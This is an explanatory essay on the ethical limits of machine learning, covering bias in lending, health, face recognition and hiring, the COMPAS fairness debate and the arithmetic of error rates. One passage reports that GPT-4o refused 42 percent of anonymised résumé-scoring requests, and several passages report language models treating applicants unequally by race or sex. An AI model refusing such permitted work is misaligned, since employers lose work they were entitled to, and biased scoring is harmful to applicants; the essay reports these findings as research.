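# Bias, Opacity and Adversarial Attack as Ethical Limitations of Machine Learning

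## How a learned system decides about a person, and what trusting it involves

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Banks use such programs to help decide who gets a loan, and employers use them to sort job applications. Courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. Three objections to trusting these decisions come up most often. The program may treat some people unfairly (bias), nobody may be able to tell why it gave the answer it gave (opacity), and someone may feed it inputs chosen to make it go wrong (adversarial attack). These objections concern both the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, and the affected person, whom the decision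 is about.

### From past cases to a decision

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay starts with records of loans it made years ago. For each borrower, the records hold inputs, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and a label, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Training is the search for a formula that predicts the labels from the inputs with as little error as possible. In the most common methods, the program starts with more or less arbitrary numerical weights, compares its predictions with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The finished formula is the model. It may be a short weighted sum, or it may be a neural network, which chains many layers of such sums and can have millions of weights or more.

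The bank then tests the model on borrowers whose records it held back from training. A model can fit its training cases by picking up coincidences in them, so only cases it was not trained on can show whether the pattern holds for other borrowers. Even a good model estimates an applicant's risk as roughly the default rate of past borrowers whose records resembled hers, so a fact about her that the bank did not record cannot help her.

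For a new applicant, the system usually produces a score, such as an estimated 22 percent chance of default. People at the bank choose a threshold based on what each kind of mistake costs, and the bank refuses everyone whose risk is above it. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, by Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, uses an example in which a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. If an applicant's chance of default is d, the expected profit on her loan is 300(1 − d) − 700d, or 300 − 1,000d dollars, which falls to zero at d = 0.3. A bank that wants the most profit will therefore refuse anyone with a risk above 30 percent, including an applicant with a risk of 40 percent, who is more likely to repay than not. This assumes that the score is calibrated, so that about 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent default, for example. The calculation leaves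 out the applicant's own loss from a wrongful refusal, such as a house she cannot buy.

A large language model can also decide whether to approve a loan. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow instructions. The bank can use it without training it on records of the bank's own borrowers. An employee writes a prompt in ordinary language that describes the applicant's finances and asks for approval or denial, and the model produces an answer, with reasons if requested. Unless the prompt asks for a numerical score, the bank has no threshold to set and can only reword its instructions. Lenders are building such models into mortgage processing, according to *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of four such models.

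### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the bank tests its trained model on 1,000 old loans whose outcomes it knows. The counts might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says refuse | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Model says approve | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model predicts whether a borrower will default. Of the 1,000 borrowers, 200 defaulted, so the base rate is 20 percent. The model flagged 80 people who repaid. These are the false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of the 800 people who repaid, or 10 percent. The model did not flag 60 people who defaulted. These are the false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of the 200 people who defaulted, or 30 percent. A "positive" here is a person the bank would refuse. Some writers, including Wattenberg and colleagues,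 count repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps the two names.

Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who defaulted, measures how far to believe a flag. The model flagged 220 people and 140 of them defaulted, so the value is about 64 percent. The other 80 were good borrowers wrongly refused. The same 80 people make up one in ten of all good borrowers and more than a third of the model's refusals. The model's overall accuracy is 86 percent, only six points more than the 80 percent it would have reached by approving everybody.

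Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the bank tolerates more risk, it refuses fewer good borrowers but suffers more defaults. No threshold eliminates both errors when the scores of people who repay and people who default overlap, as they nearly always do in practice. The bank loses money on a default and can see the loss in its accounts. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, and once the model is in use the bank will not normally learn of it, because someone who never got the loan had no chance to repay it. A bank that watches only its own losses could therefore think well of a model that wrongly refuses a great many people.

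### Relying on a system and trusting it

To rely on something is to plan on its working. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, take trust to be reliance plus some further factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in an influential account that a person can betray someone's trust, whereas mere reliance can only end in disappointment, as when an alarm clock breaks. Baier thought the further factor was goodwill, while other philosophers propose a moral commitment or the trusted person's own interest in keeping up the relationship.

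Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing one trusts, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi's *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, since they did not know this. Conversely, prejudice can lead people to doubt someone who deserves belief. Trust also differs from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) explains that in research on how people use AI advice, trust generally means the user's subjective impression of the system, and reliance means what the user does with its advice. A person who thinks poorly of a system may still have to rely on it.

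People disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can. A person can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its errors, but the system bears nobody goodwill and cannot answer for what it does, so in Ryan's view people can only rely on it. Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. The argument of *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) leads to similar advice, that people should direct their trust to those who can respond to it and take responsibility. This seems right about alarm clocks and probably right about credit models, but it leaves open whether a system deserves reliance, which a loan applicant may still want to know even if she accepts that only the bank can betray her. A model, like a person, can be trustworthy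 in this modest sense of deserving reliance, and bias, opacity and attack call that trustworthiness into question.

How much a system must do to deserve reliance depends on its use. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) defines a system as trustworthy if it can meet explicit commitments that people have set for it in advance, and those commitments need not require the same accuracy or fairness in every use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives examples of AI outputs that range from a restaurant recommendation to the denial of bail and the choice of a military target.

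A bad film recommendation does little harm. The viewer loses an evening, notices the mistake and can ignore the next suggestion. A loan applicant is in a much worse position, because she did not choose the model, cannot overrule it and will seldom be able to tell whether it was wrong about her. The bank chose to rely on the model and has its test results, but the applicant lives with the consequences. As Ryan points out, people who never chose to hand a task to AI are vulnerable to it too.

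Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that an algorithm that takes over thinking people used to do for society "inherits the social requirements" of the job. They contrast this with designing a robot arm that must not crush bystanders, which they compare to designing a flame-retardant sofa because both are engineering problems that raise no new ethical question. People expect a loan officer to judge applicants on relevant grounds and to be able to say what those grounds were, and these expectations still apply when the bank uses software instead.

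### The mortgage applicant and the luggage scanner

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm, which was part of its reason for adopting the system. Yet its approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When the algorithm is tested on ten genuine applications that a separate panel of human judges considers equally good, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

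Whether anyone can find the cause depends on the kind of model. With a complicated neural network, or an algorithm produced by simulated evolution, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to discover why, or even how, the system is sorting people by race. With a decision tree, which takes each applicant through a series of explicit questions, an auditor might discover that the algorithm uses addresses and marks down people who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas. The address would then be a proxy, meaning data that stands in for race. In either case the bank's defence fails, because deleting the race column leaves information about race in other columns.

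The case is invented, and real lending data are harder to interpret. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied confidential American mortgage records that include the results from race-blind automated underwriting systems, which assess the risk of a loan. These systems approved minority applicants less often than white ones. But minority applicants also had much lower credit scores and more debt, and these observable risk factors accounted for most of the racial gap in lenders' denials. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and the economists attribute at least some of it to risk factors they could not observe directly. A lower approval rate alone therefore does not prove the allegation made by the applicant in the story. Her case depends on the matched applications, and ten of them would be weak evidence.

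Language models allow the matched test on a far larger scale, since a researcher can resubmit the same application with one detail changed. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, did this with real loan data, signalling race either openly or through names and locations. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, with wider gaps on riskier loans. Simple changes to the prompt reduced the disparities with little downside. *Hidden in the Reasons* compared versions of real applications that placed the property in a minority or a white neighbourhood, running 267,936 evaluations under four prompts. Instructions against bias did not consistently narrow the gaps and in some conditions widened them. The four models were small by the standards of 2026, so the result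 may not carry over to larger systems, but a bank would still be unwise to rely on a prompt instruction alone.

In the other case from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a machine vision system scans airline luggage for bombs and other weapons, and someone deliberately looks for a flaw in the algorithm. They might find a shape that stops the system from recognising a pistol placed next to it in a bag. Even an excellent record on ordinary luggage is little evidence that the scanner will catch a weapon in a bag packed to exploit such a flaw.

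The two cases contain all three limitations. The applicant alleges bias, a systematic tendency of a system to treat some people or groups worse without adequate justification. Opacity keeps her, and perhaps the bank, from finding the cause. A system is opaque, or a black box, to a person who cannot know why it produced its output. The smuggler carries out an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate choice of inputs or training data intended to make a system give a wrong output.

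A system free of bias, opacity and vulnerability to adversarial attack could still fall short of being trustworthy. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), official accounts of trustworthy AI from the European Union and the OECD also cover privacy and accountability, among other things. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who call their own list incomplete, also ask that algorithms be predictable to the people they govern. They compare this to the legal rule that judges follow precedent. People can only draw up contracts if they know how a court will read them, though an engineer may wonder why anyone would tie the future to the past when methods keep improving. Similarly, a lender that changed its model every month might treat everyone fairly and still leave applicants unable to plan.

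They also want someone to be responsible when the system fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "responsibility gaps" for cases where it is unclear who should answer for harm done by an autonomous system. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that giving a human the power to overrule the machine would solve this problem in an ordinary office. An official who wrongly overrules the system will take the blame personally, while one who lets a bad decision stand can blame the machine.

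## What bias is and how it enters a system

People use "bias" to mean systematic error, unequal outcomes or unjust treatment. A system can show any one of these without the other two, so evidence of one does not by itself prove another.

### Error, unequal outcomes and injustice

Statistical bias is error that tends to go in one direction. If a model predicts a value p and the true value is t, its statistical bias is the average of p − t over many cases. Suppose a hospital's model overestimates the length of stay of every kind of patient by one day. The model has a statistical bias of one day, but it treats no group worse than another, and the ward manager can correct the error by subtracting a day from each prediction.

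Outcomes can also differ between groups without any error or injustice. A model that selects people for breast cancer screening will select far more women than men. If it estimates the risk correctly for both sexes, this difference is justified because women are at higher risk.

Suppose an employer wants to avoid hiring people who will press for higher pay, and its model marks down applicants who have belonged to a union. The model's predictions are accurate, with no systematic error, and because union members are equally common among men and women and in every racial group, the firm's hiring rates are equal by sex and race. Yet the firm penalises people for something it has no right to hold against them. Comparing union members with other applicants would reveal the penalty, but only someone who already suspected the rule would think to do so.

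The mortgage applicant in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story alleges worse treatment without adequate justification. Only the employer's model is biased in this sense. An auditor can measure errors and gaps, which are often good evidence of bias, but these measurements cannot settle whether the justification is adequate, because that is a moral or legal judgement.

### Three origins

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias into three kinds according to its cause, and researchers still use their division. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who commission and build a system. Their example is a loan program whose designer marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods, as human lenders had done. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers turn a human matter into something a computer can process.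 If a program for matching organ donors with patients lists the candidates over several screens, doctors may favour whoever appears on the first one. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or the society differ from what the designers expected. A mathematics game that rewards competition may disadvantage pupils from a culture that values cooperation.

Friedman and Nissenbaum were thinking mostly of programs with handwritten rules. In a system that learns from examples, the three origins of bias mix. An old inequality can enter the records, pass into the model through a technical choice that looked harmless, and cause harm only when an organisation uses the model for a new purpose. It is therefore more useful to trace bias through the stages of building and using such a system.

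### Choosing what to predict

Training needs a label, but organisations often have no record of the thing they care about. For example, researchers can check a court's risk score, such as COMPAS, against new arrests but not against new crimes. Hospitals want to know who needs care, but they have records of who received it.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this can matter. American health systems run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses, and they use commercial software to find those patients. The software in the study used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. The health system automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

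The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses partly reflects how often someone sees a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

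The bias came from the developers' choice of label, since they had trained the model to predict medical costs as a proxy for need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less because poverty makes care harder to reach, and because discrimination by doctors and distrust among patients reduce its use.

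To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of this disparity. The patients who joined the program were 19.2 percent Black, whereas random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

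The researchers also trained three models of their own, identical except for the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The correction required no new training method, but it depended on comparing the scores with patients' actual health, and outside researchers rarely get the data to do that.

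### Who is in the sample

Training reduces the total error over all the examples. If a group makes up 5 percent of them, the model can do badly on that group with little effect on its overall accuracy. The same imbalance in the test data will hide the problem.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found such an imbalance in two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face analysis. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then ran the portraits through three commercial products that label a face as male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces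 each product got wrong.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column could think each product was good enough for everyone. Even separate figures for sex and for skin type would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among women with darker skin. Differences in photo quality do not fully explain the result. The South African portraits had consistent lighting and poses, yet Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in them and no one else.

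The study is weaker evidence about the cause, because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that the products had been trained on too few faces like the ones they got wrong. They also mention that cameras' default settings often suit lighter skin.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) report in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies released new versions within seven months, and that by August 2018 their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37 and 22.50 percent of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that public criticism helped, though five companies are too few to prove it.

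Guessing someone's sex from a portrait is a different task from recognising the person. The American standards agency NIST has tested recognition separately. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) quotes the agency's finding that most algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The size of the difference depended on the algorithm, the application and the data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* continues to publish error rates by age, sex and race, so buyers can compare products instead of assuming that all have the same defect.

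### Proxies among the inputs

In the health algorithm, cost was a proxy used as the output. Inputs can also be proxies, as the address was in the mortgage story. If a firm trains a model on the decisions of recruiters who favoured men, the training procedure can reduce its error by giving weight to anything correlated with sex, even after the firm deletes the sex column. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, cite the best-known example, an Amazon model, reported in 2018, that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

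Their own study used about 10,000 real pairs of applicants and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés before nine language models scored them. For each model, the researchers divided the lowest rate of good scores among racial groups by the highest. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The language models' ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809, even with the personal details removed. A hiring model made by Eightfold, the researchers' employer, reached 0.957 and was also more accurate.

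Anzenberg and colleagues have a commercial interest in that comparison. They also did not compare equally qualified applicants from different racial groups, so their results cannot show how much of the difference in outcomes came from proxies for race and how much from qualifications.

### Earlier decisions that return as data

Many of the records a model learns from result from earlier decisions. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so it cannot use her case to correct its model. Obermeyer and colleagues note that algorithms in policing predict measured crime, which depends partly on how closely the police watch a group.

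A model trained on biased records can perpetuate the bias. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, but by habit the police send 60 patrols to one and 40 to the other. If each patrol records five offences, the records will show 300 in the first district and 200 in the second. A model trained on these records will place 60 percent of crime in the first district, and if the police divide their patrols accordingly, next year's records will look the same. If they instead send 70 patrols to the first district and 30 to the second, the records will show 350 offences against 150, and the gap in crime will seem to have widened. Testing the model on held-back records will not expose the mistake, because those records come from the same patrols. Exposing it would require an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of victims.

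### Use in the wrong setting

A system may also do well in one use and badly in another. British police compare pictures of suspects with a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the search software and, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, found that at a lower setting the false match rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for black subjects. The laboratory had earlier tested the live face recognition that London's police use. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, it found no statistically significant variation by race, age or sex when the threshold for a match was 0.6 or above.

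People choose the setting, sometimes with full knowledge of its effect. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces complained about a more accurate version because it produced fewer potential suspects, and got their way. The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. The ICO, the British data regulator, called it disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

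A false face recognition match harms people only when someone acts on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer could have prevented the arrest by checking the footage, though better software might have prevented the false match in the first place.

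It is unclear whether language models suit hiring, since their developers built them for general use. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies screen applicants with these models without adapting them, though reliable figures do not exist.

### Language models and the name on a résumé

If a model simply copies the prejudices in its data, as is commonly believed, a language model trained on text from a society that favours White applicants should favour them too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models with the kind of matched test that economists have long used on human employers. In one large field experiment on 108 big American firms, fictitious applications with White-sounding names received callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often.

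Gao, Jiang and Yan took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in most pairs, but it accepted only the White-coded applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded applicant in 443. The acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for White-coded applicants.

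Of the thirteen newer models, seven favoured Black-coded names by between 0.61 and 3.01 points, and these gaps remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. Two others favoured Black-coded names more weakly, and four showed no significant gap. In the test for sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, one by 5.80 points.

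Simple copying does not easily explain this. The newer models also learned from human writing, and the hiring prejudices in that writing seem unlikely to have reversed within a year or so. Gao and colleagues suspect post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. They did not test this by comparing models before and after that stage, and GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from 2023, so the comparison between generations relies on a single older model. If they are right, the copying view still holds in a weaker form, because post-training also uses examples and human ratings. But the developers choose those examples, so they cannot attribute the result to society alone.

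GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap is not directly comparable with the 1.6-point gap in the field experiment, because the model accepted 91 percent of applicants, far more than any real employer would call. It rejected about 10 percent of Black-coded applicants and 8 percent of White-coded ones, a sizeable difference in the risk of rejection.

A test based on names and one-word answers can also miss some bias. A name is only one sign of race, and a model that ignores it might still react to a school, an address or a club. A yes or no doesn't show how strongly the model favours one applicant over another, which matters when an employer ranks hundreds of people and calls the top ten. The researchers used a single prompt and turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Karvonen and Marks have found that more realistic hiring prompts can reveal bias that a simpler test misses. Some of the names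 come from an experiment published in 2004, and newer models may have learned from discussions of it how a fair screener is supposed to answer.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. The models scored résumés with female names 0.162 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, as expected when nothing else about the applicant varied. It also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the requests.

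Equal callback rates across groups would not show that a model can pick good staff, so Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better applicant in 96 percent of cases on average, and smaller, older models generally did worse. When the applicants were equally qualified, the models should have declined to choose, but they did not reliably do so. Some models favoured Black and women candidates in some occupations, including software engineering, which fits the pattern Gao, Jiang and Yan found.

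### What the courts have decided in Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at firms using its software, and that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

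In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who delegate screening to it. This matters to other vendors, who might have assumed that only employers could be liable. She rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She left in place the claim of disparate impact, which alleges that a practice neutral on its face falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient business need. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. In June 2026, Gao and colleagues report, a judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers.

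None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone. To decide whether a lawsuit may go ahead, a court asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. The experiments with language models don't show whether Workday's software discriminates either, since they tested general-purpose models, not Workday's product.

### Why biased treatment is wrong

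One answer is that it shows disrespect. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them by marking them as having lower moral worth. Whether it demeans them depends on history and social meaning as well as intention. This explains why rejecting applicants for having Black-sounding names is worse than rejecting them for having surnames that begin with S, though both rules are arbitrary. The health algorithm is a hard case for this account. As far as anyone knows, its makers did not think less of Black patients, and the patients never saw their scores. One could reply that running a program for sick people without checking whom it leaves out is a form of disregard. This reply is convincing for a manufacturer that had the data, but less so for a small clinic that bought the product in good faith.

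Hellman has since argued that people also have a duty not to compound earlier injustice. A decision compounds an injustice when it treats the harm someone has already suffered as a reason to impose more. The health algorithm closely fits this description, since it gave Black patients less help because they had received less care before. But the account is harder to apply to the newer language models. If a model rejects a man because of his male name, he seems to have a complaint even if the rejection does not build on any earlier injustice to him. The account may also be too broad. If past discrimination has left someone too poor to repay a loan, a bank that refuses her builds on that injustice, but lending to her might harm her more. Hellman's duty is best treated as one consideration among several.

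A simpler view, which many people hold, is that a decision should rest on relevant criteria, and that race and sex are irrelevant to whether someone can do a job. On this view the man with the male name has the same complaint as the woman from the chess club. The view runs into difficulty when an irrelevant-seeming criterion predicts something the employer cares about. Suppose women in their thirties leave a certain job sooner, on average, than men of the same age. An employer who wants long service could then improve its forecasts by considering sex, but most people would still object on behalf of a woman who intends to stay. A defender of the view can reply that a criterion is relevant only if it bears on ability to do the work, even if others are statistically linked to profit, but the defender then needs a separate argument for which goals count. Machine learning makes this difficulty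 worse, because training keeps whatever predicts the label. The word "women's" helped predict whom Amazon's recruiters had preferred, although it has nothing to do with whether an applicant can write software.

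## Whether a risk score can be fair to every group

When a court decides whether to hold a defendant before trial, most people accept that the chance of another crime is relevant. But a score that estimates this chance may still treat groups unfairly. The best-known argument concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that rates defendants from 1 to 10. It uses a questionnaire that asks about matters such as earlier arrests, housing, employment and drug use, but not about race. Many American states and counties use its ratings in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

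### What ProPublica counted

In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an article by the news organisation ProPublica, accused the COMPAS risk score of bias against black defendants. It illustrated the charge with two people from Broward County, Florida. Borden, a young black woman rated high risk, had faced no new charges. Prater, a white man rated low risk, was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. The reporters also counted errors across the county. They did not need the formula, which was a trade secret, because they could compare the ratings with the defendants' later records.

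According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the ratings of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were rated before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, labels ratings of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high ratings together as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low ones. The table gives ProPublica's results for the black and white defendants whom it believed it could follow for two years.

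| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk rating from COMPAS. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than black ones to have received a lower-risk rating. When ProPublica used a stricter cut-off and counted only "high" ratings, the gap among people with no new arrest widened, and black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to have been flagged.

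Different criminal histories explain part of the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the data and found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72.

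Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias, citing the last row of the table. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge who saw the label had about the same reason to expect a new arrest in either case. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same rating were arrested again at about the same rate.

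ProPublica and Northpointe both counted the people wrongly flagged, but ProPublica divided that number by everyone with no new arrest and Northpointe divided it by everyone flagged. The two measures are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is one minus the positive predictive value. On that definition, ProPublica would have found only a small difference, with a rate of 37 percent for black defendants and 41 percent for white ones.

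Northpointe also accused the reporters of ignoring base rates. In reply, ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited likelihood ratios, which compare how often people who were and were not rearrested had been flagged. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica inferred that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged black one, but its own table shows the opposite. A likelihood ratio measures how far a flag should shift a judge's estimate from the base rate, which was higher for black defendants.

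According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a separate error in constructing the two-year sample inflated the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why both sides could be right

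Chouldechova showed that the two findings were connected by arithmetic. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

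FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 50 and 20 percent, and the tool has a PPV of 70 percent and an FNR of 30 percent in both. It then wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people without the outcome in the first group, a false positive rate of 30 percent, and 60 of the 800 in the second, a rate of 7.5 percent.

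| | 50 percent group | 20 percent group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Missed | 150 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In both groups, three in ten flags are wrong. But 150 of the 500 people who will not have the outcome are flagged in the 50 percent group, compared with 60 of 800 in the 20 percent group. A person who will not have the outcome is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the 50 percent group, even if the designer never considered group membership.

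The designer can equalise the false positive rates only by making another measure unequal. Keeping the PPV at 70 percent and cutting the FPR of the 50 percent group to 7.5 percent would raise that group's FNR to 82.5 percent. The designer could instead accept an FPR and an FNR of 30 percent in both groups. The 20 percent group would then have 240 wrong flags and 140 correct ones, so its PPV would fall to 37 percent. Chouldechova thinks that unequal predictive values may be the best choice in some cases. With COMPAS, giving black defendants the same false positive rate and predictive value as white defendants would have meant missing about 70 percent of the black defendants who had a new arrest.

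Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that state a probability. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, meaning that among people given the same score, the share who have the outcome matches that score. The average score must be the same in both groups for people who have the outcome, and also for people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

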